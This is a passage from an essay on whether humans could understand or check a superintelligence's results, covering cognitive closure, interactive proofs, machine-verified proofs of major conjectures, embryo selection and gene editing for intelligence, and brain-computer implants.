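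Bostrom's *quality* superintelligence would be on the far side of such a gap. In *Superintelligence*, he points out that some otherwise capable people lack one particular mental skill, which suggests that some skills need their own circuitry as well as general brainpower. Someone born unable to recognise faces, for instance, doesn't learn to do it by thinking harder. There may be equally useful skills that no human has. A tool can sometimes stand in for the missing circuitry, since a phone can put names to faces, though its owner still won't find the faces familiar. Bostrom also argues that any form of superintelligence could eventually build the other forms, and that people have the same "indirect reach" if they can build one. In that case, people could cross the gap only by building a superintelligence.

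### Truths outside a mind's reach

The philosopher Colin McGinn made the idea of a gap in kind precise in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A mind is *cognitively closed* to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to understand that theory. Closure depends on the mind, so a theory that is closed to a monkey may be open to a person, and a closed theory need not be mysterious in itself. McGinn thinks people are closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. He argues that we learn about consciousness only through introspection and about neurons only through observation, and he doubts that we can form any concept that would connect the two.

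Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, objected that monkeys don't even understand the questions they can't answer, whereas people can ask how brains produce consciousness. This weakens the analogy with monkeys but doesn't settle the matter, because a short question can have a very long answer. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, can be stated in one sentence. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a proof that is 17 million lines of code long.

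Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* quotes a similar suggestion by the astrophysicist Martin Rees, that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. The Oxford physicist and quantum computing pioneer David Deutsch compares this view to believing that gods cause natural events on a whim. The article sides with Rees, on the grounds that natural selection shaped people to reproduce, not to understand black holes. But natural selection didn't shape people to understand quantum theory either. Evolution doesn't guarantee that people can understand everything, but it also gives us no reason to put the limit in any particular place.

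### Universal explainers

Deutsch calls people *universal explainers*. He argues that the ability to create explanations is something a mind either has or lacks, and that any mind with this ability can understand whatever can be understood. Part of his case comes from the theory of computation:

1. A universal computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory, as Alan Turing showed in 1936.
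2. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can do whatever a universal computer does. Turing based his machine on a clerk doing sums.
3. A universal computer can simulate any physical process, including the thinking of a superintelligence.
4. A person could therefore carry out every step of a superintelligence's thinking, and would differ from it only in speed and memory.
5. So people can understand anything that a superintelligence can understand.

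On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch says that people and artificial general intelligence have the same range. He argues that if a brain lacks the hardware for something, an artificial device could send the signals and adjust the chemicals that the missing tissue would have, so a person who couldn't feel love could then feel it. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, disputes his assumptions about expanding the brain's speed and memory.

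The weak point is the move from step 4 to step 5, because people can execute a program without understanding what it does. A language model with 175 billion connections needs about 350 billion multiplications and additions to write one token. A person doing one per second without stopping would need about 11,000 years. If all eight billion people shared the work and lost no time passing numbers around, they could finish in under a minute, but none of them would learn from their arithmetic what the model was writing about. John Searle made the same point in 1980 with his Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces sensible Chinese replies by following a rule book.

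Deutsch likes to quote Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. A reply in *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, a LessWrong discussion, is that the pencil helped Einstein remember things and catch mistakes, but the important points ended up back in his head. As with Towell's notebook of 500 variables, paper helps only as far as the person can take in what is on it.

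Deutsch can accept that executing a program isn't the same as understanding it, because people can also look for a shorter explanation of what the program does. They have been remarkably good at this. Schoolchildren now do multiplications that were laborious for educated Romans, because somebody invented a better way of writing numbers. His claim then depends on whether every explanation a machine could find can be divided into pieces small enough for a person to understand, each of which can serve as a single idea in the next. Steps 1 to 4 don't establish that, and nobody has proved it. It is also hard to test because, according to another contribution to the same discussion, people can't think of what they can't think of and can only notice that they are confused.

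Even if Deutsch is right, nobody lives long enough to make up for a billionfold difference in speed, but faster hardware and more memory would be enough to close the gap. If McGinn is right, augmentation would also have to change which concepts a brain can form.

### Checking an answer without finding it

Somebody who can't find an answer may still be able to check one. The number 8,051 is the product of two primes. To find them, you could try dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on, and you would succeed at the 23rd prime, 83. If somebody tells you that the answer is 83 × 97, you need only one multiplication to confirm it. Adding two digits to the number makes the search up to ten times as long, but the multiplication barely changes. Better methods of finding factors exist, but they also slow down much faster than multiplication does. (C-test ONE relies on a similar asymmetry when a weak model certifies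 problems for stronger ones.)

Most computer scientists believe that many problems have answers that are much easier to check than to find, but no one has proved it. The open question, called P versus NP, is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI* ("A famous mathematician is stunned by recent discoveries made with AI") reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson now thinks for the first time that a solution may be approaching. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how slow every method must be for one such problem. If the disproof is correct, that problem can be solved faster than most experts assumed, but solving it may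 still take far longer than checking an answer.

This kind of checking often works only when the answer is yes. A machine can prove that some seating plan keeps all the feuding relatives apart by producing that plan, but it has no equally short way to prove that no plan does.

### Questioning a stronger mind

*Interactive proofs*, which computer scientists introduced in 1985, solve part of this problem. A weak *verifier* questions a powerful *prover*, choosing some of the questions at random. The method must let an honest prover convince the verifier and almost always prevent a dishonest one from doing so.

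The standard example uses networks. If six people each phone two others, they might form one ring of six or two rings of three. Two networks are *isomorphic* if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two networks are isomorphic by giving the renaming. To show that they are not, it would apparently have to rule out every renaming, and with 50 points there are more than 10<sup>64</sup>.

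In 1986, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson published a way round this. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two networks, renames its points at random, and asks the prover which network the scrambled copy came from. If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, the copy could equally well have come from either, so the prover can only guess. A false claim survives *k* rounds with probability

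$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k}$$

which is about one in a billion after thirty rounds. A prover that was a billion times smarter would do no better, because the copy contains no trace of the coin toss.

Random questions can also expose a false total when a sum has too many terms for anyone to add up. Suppose a prover states the total of a formula over every way of setting 100 switches to 0 or 1, which is about 10<sup>30</sup> terms. The prover first sends a shorter formula *g*(*x*), in which the first switch is an unknown *x* and the other 99 are already summed. The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) equals the stated total, picks a random number *r*, and has the prover justify *g*(*r*) in the same way using the second switch. After 100 rounds, every switch has been set to a random number, and the verifier can calculate the one remaining value alone.

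A prover that lied about the total has to send a false *g*. Two different formulas whose highest power is *d* agree for at most *d* values of *x*, so *g*(*r*) will almost certainly be false too. The prover then has to defend another falsehood in every round until the last calculation exposes it. If the highest power is 10 and the verifier picks from about a trillion numbers, with all arithmetic done modulo a prime of that size, the lie has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of succeeding.

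Adi Shamir extended this technique in 1990 to prove that two classes of yes-or-no questions, IP and PSPACE, are identical. IP contains the questions that a verifier can settle by such questioning, with work that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE contains those that a computer can answer with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. Both include the question of whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size.

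The verifier can therefore be far weaker than the prover. At one operation per term, 500,000 H100 chips would need about 80 years to add up the 10<sup>30</sup> terms, and a machine a billion times faster would need two and a half seconds. The verifier would do the same 100 rounds of work either way. But the theorem doesn't show how to build the prover, and for many questions in PSPACE, nobody knows how to build one that could finish in time.

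The verifier also needs a source of randomness that the prover can't predict or influence. A prover that could see the coin tosses would pass every round of the network test, even if the two networks were the same. The claim has to be precise enough for a computer to work with, too. A forecast that a drug will cure 60 percent of patients doesn't follow from any axioms, so somebody has to give the drug to patients and count how many are cured. People can check whether a plan's conclusions follow from its assumptions, but they need other evidence about whether the assumptions are true or how rivals will react. No proof can show that an outcome is good until people have agreed on a definition of "good", and a machine might then satisfy the definition in a way none of them wanted.

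### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematics meets these conditions better than almost any other subject, and machines now produce more of it than people can read. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model attempted about 4,000 open problems. They also report that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 percent of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27 percent.

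Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a Lean proof breaks the argument into tiny steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. This check requires no insight into the subject. Unlike the verifier in an interactive proof, the kernel uses no questions or randomness, but it needs the complete written proof. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42 percent of the results, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third.

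The rest depend on readers to check them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of some of the manuscripts, quotes OpenAI's warning that some results without Lean proofs "could have issues". According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day, after finding a sign error that invalidated one argument and affected two related papers, and it revised 14 others. Mistakes can spread this way because the manuscripts build on one another. A 62-page proof about which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results that nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

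With a Lean proof, a person only has to check the statement, which can be very short. One paper takes 199 pages to prove that the zeta function, which governs the distribution of the primes, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had never been able to rule them out. Leech and colleagues note that the Lean statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, which leaves little room for trickery. But a person still has to decide whether those nine lines state the intended theorem. Leech and colleagues wrote in their 10 October article that nobody had yet confirmed this for the release as a whole.

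OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids, had both a written proof and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The result is therefore probably correct, but anyone who studied the paper to learn why it's true might have learned an argument that Lean never checked.

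Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November. The Lean and Mathlib communities checked this proof more thoroughly. They put the statement of the hypothesis in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that the 17 million lines prove exactly that statement. They then ran the proof through several checkers, some written by outsiders in other programming languages, since the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. A day after the release, they declared full confidence in the proof, although no person had read it.

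### Knowing that and understanding why

The odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and 7 add up to 16, which is 4 squared. A computer can confirm that the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*<sup>2</sup>, and we would then know it is true. A square made of tiles shows why it is true. Each new odd number is an L-shaped border that turns the square into the next larger one. Someone who has seen this can also work out 7 + 9 + 11 without adding, because those three borders turn a 3-by-3 square into a 6-by-6 one, which takes 36 − 9 = 27 tiles.

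The mathematicians in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believe that the Navier–Stokes proof is correct, but so far they have learned very little from its 166 pages. Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked on the problem himself, had hoped that a deeper understanding of the equations would provide new tools for studying turbulence and the lift of aircraft. Knowing that the proof is correct doesn't provide those tools. People who can only check results can use them safely, but they have to go back to the machine whenever the problem changes.

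It is too early to blame this on the limits of human minds. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the paper "is not written for humans" and could advance the field after "some serious re-writing". In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician's colleague says he would have put one of the 722 manuscripts straight in the bin if he had received it as a journal editor. Both complaints could equally be about a paper that a person had written badly.

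Even before machines began to write mathematics, people had accepted results that none of them fully understood. The classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry in algebra, fills tens of thousands of pages by many authors. Quanta Magazine reports that no human had understood all of it when the startup Axiom Math used AI to translate it into Lean and found 96 minor errors in 47 papers. For the Riemann hypothesis, even the discoverer, Alpöge, admitted to a limited mastery of some of the mathematics and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026).

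Machine-checked proofs could eventually provide evidence about cognitive closure, because they let people know that something is true before they understand why. If mathematicians had studied a verified proof for decades, with AI teachers to help them, and still couldn't say why the theorem holds, McGinn's view would look more plausible. So far, mathematicians have had only weeks or months. People have also already learned new ideas from chess and Go programs. Some of the new mathematics is closer to existing human ideas than its length suggests. According to Leech and colleagues, the 199-page paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together.

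## Raising human intelligence by biological means

Biological augmentation would change the brain itself. The methods range from a pill that works for an afternoon to plans for children more able than almost anyone alive. Researchers usually express the gains in IQ points, with 15 points to a standard deviation. These points can be used to compare differences between scores but not ratios, so a person with an IQ of 150 is not 1.5 times as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 100.

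### Drugs, stimulation and schooling

Stimulants do little to improve healthy people's thinking. In *How Effective Are Pharmaceuticals for Cognitive Enhancement in Healthy Adults?* (2020), Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled the trials and found that methylphenidate (Ritalin) raised performance on mental tests by 0.21 standard deviations and modafinil by 0.12, while amphetamine had no clear effect. On an IQ scale, those gains would be about three and two points, and they last only until the drug wears off. In 2023, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 people stimulants or a placebo and asked them to fill a virtual knapsack with the most valuable items. On the drugs, people worked longer and tried more combinations, but their solutions were slightly worse on average.

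Studies of whether weak electric currents through the scalp improve thinking have had mixed results. In 2015, Jared Horvath and colleagues reviewed studies of single sessions of steady current and found no reliable effect on how well healthy people think. In 2023, Shrey Grover and colleagues reviewed 102 studies of alternating current and found modest to moderate improvements. Nobody has shown that either kind of current permanently raises a healthy person's general intelligence.

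A year of school raises intelligence test scores about as much as a dose of methylphenidate, and the gain lasts. The effect is hard to measure because cleverer pupils also tend to stay in school longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's *How much does education improve intelligence?* (2018) pooled studies designed to isolate the effect of schooling, with more than 600,000 participants. The gain was 1 to 5 IQ points for each additional year, and it persisted across the lifespan.

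The highest estimate, 5.2 points, comes from comparing children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but differ by a year of lessons. Where governments made pupils stay in school longer, each added year raised scores by 2.1 points. The estimate for a year of higher education is only 1.2 points, and *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* questions even that. The higher education studies compare people who had equal scores before some of them went to university. But a single test measures ability imperfectly, so the future students may already have been a little more able than their scores showed.

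*Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* uses genetic variants associated with longer schooling to estimate that each extra year raises intelligence by 2.4 points. The method assumes that the variants don't affect intelligence in any other way, which is hard to guarantee. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, studied 6,567 children aged 9 to 11. Two years of school affected the children's test results more than differences in either their genetic scores or their families' social status did.

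Schooling can't raise intelligence indefinitely, because each year of it takes a year of life and later years seem to add less. The largest gain across whole populations is the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores during the twentieth century. A 2015 meta-analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek estimated the rise at 2.8 IQ points per decade. Scores have since stopped rising or begun to fall in several rich countries. Psychologists also doubt that all of the gain was in general intelligence, because people improved much more on some kinds of question than on others.

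### Choosing among embryos

In IVF, a clinic fertilises several eggs and the parents or doctors choose which embryo to implant. A company can read the DNA in a few cells from each embryo and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait from many genetic variants that each have a small effect. To build a score for intelligence, researchers compare the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people and estimate how much each variant raises or lowers the result. An embryo's score is the sum of the estimates for the variants it carries.

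Parents who implant the highest-scoring of *n* embryos instead of a random one can expect a gain of

$$\text{gain} = E_n \times \sigma_{\text{sib}}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{sib}} = 15\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{2}}$$

*E<sub>n</sub>* is how far above the mean the largest of *n* random draws from a normal distribution falls on average, in standard deviations. *R*<sup>2</sup> is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains, and σ<sub>sib</sub> is the standard deviation of the predictions among siblings, in IQ points. The 2 is there because children of the same parents have only about half the genetic variance of the whole population.

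If a genetic score explains 10 percent of the variance in IQ, its predictions have a standard deviation of √0.10 × 15 = 4.74 points across the population and 3.35 points among siblings. The highest-scoring of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so selecting it would raise IQ by an expected 1.54 × 3.35, or about 5 points. Selecting from a thousand embryos would raise the expected gain to only 11 points.

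Published estimates differ mainly in how accurate a score they assume. *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) gives a gain of 11.5 points for the best of ten, which by the formula requires a score that explains half of all variation in IQ. Shulman and Bostrom still expected the impact over the next 50 years to be "likely not drastic". *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani and colleagues, 2019) reports an average gain of about 2.5 points, using the much weaker scores then available. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gives an upper limit of 9 points for the best of ten if a score captured everything that common variants contribute. A critic's simulation of 100,000 families, in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, put the limit at about 6 points.

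The boldest commercial claim comes from the American startup Nucleus Genomics, which in September 2026 advertised a model that can "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points", according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). The 14 points are the expected difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Without a test, parents would get an average embryo rather than the lowest-scoring one, so the expected gain from testing is half as large, as the company acknowledges in its whitepaper.

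| Estimate | Share of IQ variance explained | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues | about 4% (implied) | 3 points |
| *Science fictions are outpacing science facts*, upper limit | about 14% (implied) | 6 points |
| Nucleus | 19% | 7 points |
| Gwern, upper limit for common variants | 33% | 9 points |
| Shulman and Bostrom | 50% (implied) | 11.5 points |

Polygenic scores usually predict differences between strangers better than differences between siblings. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* explains that genetically similar people tend to live in the same regions and share social circumstances. A variant that is common in a prosperous region with good schools will appear to raise intelligence even if it does nothing. A variant that makes parents read more may also help their children through the books in the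 house, whether or not the children inherit it. All the embryos of one couple would grow up in the same region and the same home, so choosing between them captures none of these effects.

This objection was stronger against older scores, because companies now test theirs on siblings. Nucleus' 19 percent comes from about 40,000 siblings in the UK Biobank. Aporia's *A new polygenic score for intelligence* describes another proprietary score, which explains 16 percent of the variance in general cognitive ability and only slightly less among siblings. However, the Biobank's reasoning test is very short, and Nucleus adjusts its result upwards to allow for the test's unreliability. The siblings all had European ancestry. The score that Aporia describes kept only 64 percent of its strength among black Americans, which would reduce a gain of 7 points to about 4.5.

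Even if Nucleus' figures are right, they are averages. The score leaves about four fifths of the variation among siblings unexplained, so about three times in ten, a random embryo from the same couple would have become a more able child than the selected one. The National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's watchdog, recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately identify the smartest embryo, and Nucleus said it would appeal. In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening at all. Scientists are divided, according to *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026).

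*Science fictions are outpacing science facts* compares its limit of 6 points with the 8 points by which a person's IQ score typically differs between two sittings of a test. This is a fair warning to parents that they may never notice the gain in their own child, but it is less relevant to a whole population, where random differences between sittings cancel out and a gain of 6 points would remain. Nobody has yet been able to check the predictions on adults. City News Service's *Super babies?* reported in March 2026 that there were probably only hundreds of screened children worldwide and that the oldest were just over five.

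Selecting for one trait can also change others. AFHU, an American charity that supports the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, warned when it announced Karavani's study that variants linked to high IQ are also somewhat linked to anorexia. Parents who want a tall, healthy and clever child have to compromise, because the embryo with the best score for one trait may have the worst for another.

### Selecting again and again

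Ordinary embryo selection yields small gains partly because parents can choose only among the gene combinations that chance produces. Breeders produce much larger changes by selecting in every generation. In 2014, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised chickens from a 1957 strain and a 2005 strain on the same feed. At eight weeks, the older strain averaged 0.9 kilograms and the newer one 4.2 kilograms.

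Stephen Hsu, a physicist who co-founded the embryo-testing company Genomic Prediction, has argued that intelligence has similar room to grow. Suppose that 10,000 variants affect it, each by the same small amount, and that a person has an even chance of inheriting the better version of each. An average person then has 5,000 of the better versions, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = 50.$$

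Somebody with all 10,000 favourable variants would have 5,000 more than the average person, a difference of 100 standard deviations. The real number is uncertain because variants differ in frequency and size of effect, but when thousands of small effects add up to a trait, nobody comes close to having all the favourable ones.

The weak point is the assumption that genetic effects keep adding up so far beyond any existing person. Geneticists have good evidence that the effects roughly add up within the normal range, but no evidence from brains 20 or 50 standard deviations above it. The chickens are mixed evidence, because selection took them far outside the range of their ancestors, but modern meat chickens often have weak legs and overworked hearts.

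*Iterated embryo selection* would compress generations of breeding into a few years. A laboratory would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine them into new embryos, and repeat the cycle before anyone was born. Benson-Tilsen's *Methods for strong human germline engineering* (2025) surveys this and other ways to go beyond ordinary embryo selection. Benson-Tilsen, who isn't a biologist, describes everything except ordinary embryo selection as speculative in humans. He assumes a polygenic score that correlates with IQ at 0.4, so each standard deviation gained on the score corresponds to 0.4 × 15 = 6 IQ points.

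One of his proposals is to choose chromosomes individually. An embryo comes as a package, with good and bad chromosomes together. If a laboratory could assemble a cell from the best ones, it could gain something at each position. One chromosome accounts for about 1/46 of the genetic variance, so its standard deviation is 1/√46 of the whole genome's. Eggs and sperm carry reshuffled versions of the parents' chromosomes, and Benson-Tilsen estimates that choosing among these versions would gain about one such standard deviation per chromosome. Leaving out the two sex chromosomes, the total is

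$$44 \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{46}} \approx 6.5$$

standard deviations on the score, or about 40 IQ points, from just two parents. Chromosomes from many donors would give more.

| Method | Gain in IQ points | Missing technique |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 embryos | 10 | a plentiful supply of eggs |
| Best of 1,000 eggs with the best of 10,000 sperm | 21 | making eggs from stem cells, and reading a sperm's DNA without destroying it |
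| Best chromosomes of one couple | 40 | moving chromosomes between cells intact |
| Repeated selection in stem cells | 60 or more | making stem cells divide as they do when forming eggs and sperm, and then preparing their DNA for an embryo |
| Best chromosomes of 10,000 people, combined with one woman's egg | 80 | moving chromosomes between cells intact |

These results come from simplified models. If part of the correlation of 0.4 comes from social effects that siblings share, all the gains shrink in proportion. With a correlation of 0.3, for instance, the gain of 40 points would become 30.

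Benson-Tilsen thinks the main bottleneck is getting the right chemical marks onto an embryo's DNA, rather than the score or the assembly of the genome. These marks switch genes on and off, and ordinary cells have the wrong ones for an embryo. The scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep in the 1990s transferred DNA from 277 adult cells into eggs. Only 29 developed far enough to implant, and one lamb was born. Those odds would be unacceptable for children, and Benson-Tilsen also worries that embryos with almost the right marks could survive to birth with serious defects.

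The natural way to set the marks is to grow real eggs or sperm. Japanese researchers produced fertile mice from laboratory-made eggs in 2016, but human eggs have proved much harder to make. Biologists can turn human skin or blood cells into cells that resemble very immature eggs, but they can't yet reproduce the long period of growth in which an egg acquires most of its marks. In 2025, Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon instead put the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs. About 9 percent of the fertilised eggs developed for six days, and all of those had abnormal chromosomes. Conception, a startup backed by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, is trying to make eggs from blood cells, but City News Service still described such work as early-stage research in 2026.

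### Editing genes

Selection can only use variants that the parents or donors already have, but gene editing could add others. The original CRISPR method uses a protein that cuts DNA at a chosen place and relies on the cell to repair the break, which is dangerous in embryos. Zimmer (2026) reported in The New York Times that when Dieter Egli of Columbia University tried to correct a mutation that causes blindness, the repair failed in about half of the embryos. Some lost long stretches of DNA, and others lost the whole chromosome. Base editing, a method from 2016, changes a single letter of DNA by nicking only one strand, and usually does less damage.

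Even if editing were safer, the gain would be limited by how many edits an embryo can take and how little each one adds. In *Embryo editing*, the largest effect Gwern found for a common variant in a 2015 study was about half an IQ point. An embryo could take perhaps 10 or 20 edits before its first cell divides. Twenty edits worth half a point each would add 10 points if they all worked. But variants close together on a chromosome are usually inherited together, so researchers often can't tell which of about five neighbours has the effect. If they had to guess each time, the expected gain would fall to about two points.

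Larger gains would take hundreds of edits, made over several rounds in cells kept alive in a laboratory. At 20 edits every two weeks, 300 edits would take seven months, during which the cells gather mutations and lose the chemical marks they need to form an embryo. If biologists overcome these problems, editing could eventually surpass selection, because it could add helpful variants from anyone. Rare variants with large effects would be the most tempting targets, but they are also the most likely to have harmful side effects.

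Adults can't benefit from changes to embryos, so a few enthusiasts have proposed editing genes in the brains of living people. A gene editor would have to get past the barrier that keeps most large molecules in the blood out of the brain, then make hundreds of changes in a large share of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Current methods reach only a small fraction of cells in living tissue. The treatment could also provoke an immune reaction, or cause cancer if an edit goes wrong in a cell that can still divide. Many of the genetic variants that affect intelligence probably act while the brain is developing, so changing them in an adult might achieve little even if delivery were perfect.

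The law is another obstacle. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist behind the first edited babies, went to prison for three years. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the country's drug regulator from considering any trial that would produce an edited baby. Embryo selection is much less restricted in the United States. The American company Herasight screens embryos for height, longevity and IQ as well as disease (Stein, 2026, *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*). British clinics may test embryos only for serious medical conditions, not for predicted intelligence.

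### How much a brain can hold

Higher intelligence doesn't necessarily require a much larger head. In a 2015 meta-analysis of 88 studies, Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, so differences in volume account for only about 6 percent of the variation in IQ. Men's brains are about a tenth larger than women's on average, but men and women have nearly the same average IQ. If the correlation holds at the extremes, people 60 IQ points above average would have brains roughly a tenth larger than normal (about one standard deviation), which skulls can easily accommodate.

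Much larger brains would run into physical limits. An adult's skull can't expand, and a baby's head already barely fits through the birth canal, though caesarean sections remove that restriction. Energy is less of a problem than it was for our ancestors. The brain uses 20 watts, about a fifth of the energy the body uses at rest. Doubling the amount of brain tissue would require another 400 kilocalories a day, which most people in rich countries could easily eat. The body would still have to supply the extra tissue with blood and get rid of its heat.

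Distance is harder to overcome, because signals in a larger brain have further to travel, and many of the fibres between its two halves carry them at around 10 metres per second or less. Thicker fibres are faster, but they take up space and push everything else further apart. A larger brain therefore has to devote a larger share of its volume to wiring. The neuroscientist Michel Hofman modelled this trade-off in 2001 and concluded that processing power would peak at a volume of about 3,500 cubic centimetres, between two and three times the present size. The exact figure depends on his assumptions, but slow nerve signals would limit any arrangement of neurons. A biological brain could still improve in other ways, such as through better connections or more reliable neurons, but nobody knows by how much.

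Benson-Tilsen accepts that there is a limit to how far IQ can safely be raised and that the limit is unknown. Hsu's figure of 100 standard deviations is what human genetic variants might add up to in theory, and nobody has a method for achieving it. The largest gain for which Benson-Tilsen's survey gives both a definite method and a number is 80 points, or 5.3 standard deviations, using chromosomes from 10,000 people. Nucleus' gain of 7 points is about half a standard deviation. Adding 80 points to an average IQ would give a child an IQ of 180. About one person in 20 million reaches that level, which would be about 400 people alive today.

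## Connecting brains to computers

Most biological methods of raising intelligence would help only people who haven't been born yet, and none can make neurons as fast as transistors. A brain-computer interface could help adults, and in principle could also let them use circuits that don't have a neuron's limits.

### How an implant reads and writes

Neurons communicate in spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. An electrode can detect the spikes of the nearest neurons. Neuralink, a company that Elon Musk co-founded, uses a surgical robot to insert 1,024 electrodes on flexible threads into the brain area that controls the hand. The implant sends its recordings to a computer, where a program called a decoder infers which movement the person is attempting.

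Many neurons in this area fire fastest when the person tries to move in one particular direction. A simple decoder therefore sets the cursor's velocity to

$$v = \sum_i w_i\,(r_i - \bar r_i)$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the current firing rate at electrode *i*, and the barred *r<sub>i</sub>* is its average rate. The weight *w<sub>i</sub>* is an arrow that shows which way and how strongly extra firing at that electrode pushes the cursor. To find the weights, the software shows a moving cursor while the person tries to move a hand along with it, then picks the weights that best reproduce the cursor's movement.

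Speech implants work similarly. Ta Nea's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026) ("The hour of telepathy has come! Neuralink turned a patient's thoughts into speech") describes Neuralink's VOICE trial. The implant records from brain areas that control the mouth, tongue and vocal cords. Software turns the signals into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, and then into words, which a computer speaks in a copy of the patient's voice. Kenneth Shock, who has the nerve disease ALS, trained the system by saying sentences aloud, then mouthing them, then saying them only in his mind. Despite the headline, the decoder relies on commands for speaking and doesn't read ideas that Shock hasn't yet put into words.

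The signals drift, partly because the electrodes shift. Neuralink's participants used to spend about 55 minutes a week recalibrating their decoders, according to Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) ("50,000 hours of human brain work taught Neuralink a new trick"). The company then cut this to ten minutes a week for some of them by training new software on 50,000 hours of recordings. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that engineers also moved a model from one participant to another, leaving 99 percent of its weights unchanged, and that it still worked better than the second person's existing decoder. Different brains therefore seem to represent hand movements in fairly similar ways.

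A device writes signals into the brain by passing a small current through an electrode, which makes nearby neurons fire. Cochlear implants have done this for decades, stimulating the hearing nerve through about 20 electrodes. Adults who receive one often need months of practice to understand speech well. Eye implants performed much worse for years, but in 2025 Frank Holz and colleagues reported that a new retinal chip, PRIMA, had let most of 32 patients read letters again.

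Other companies are trying different approaches. Synchron threads a mesh of 16 electrodes through a vein to lie beside the brain's hand area, which avoids opening the skull but picks up only the combined activity of many neurons. In late 2025, Paradromics received permission for a speech trial of its 421-electrode device in the United States. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, announced about $250 million of funding in January 2026 and wants to replace electrodes with molecules and ultrasound.

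### How fast the implants are

In a common test of cursor control, the computer highlights one square of a grid at a time and the person has to select it. *Chronically Stable, High‐Resolution Micro‐Electrocorticographic Brain‐Computer Interfaces for Real‐Time Motor Decoding* gives a usual formula for the score:

$$\text{bits per second} = \frac{\log_2 N \times \max(S-F,\ 0)}{T}$$

*N* is the number of possible targets, *S* the number of hits, *F* the number of misses and *T* the time in seconds. On a grid of 1,024 squares, each hit counts for ten bits. Someone who makes 70 hits and 2 misses in a minute scores (70 − 2) × 10 / 60, or 11.3 bits per second.

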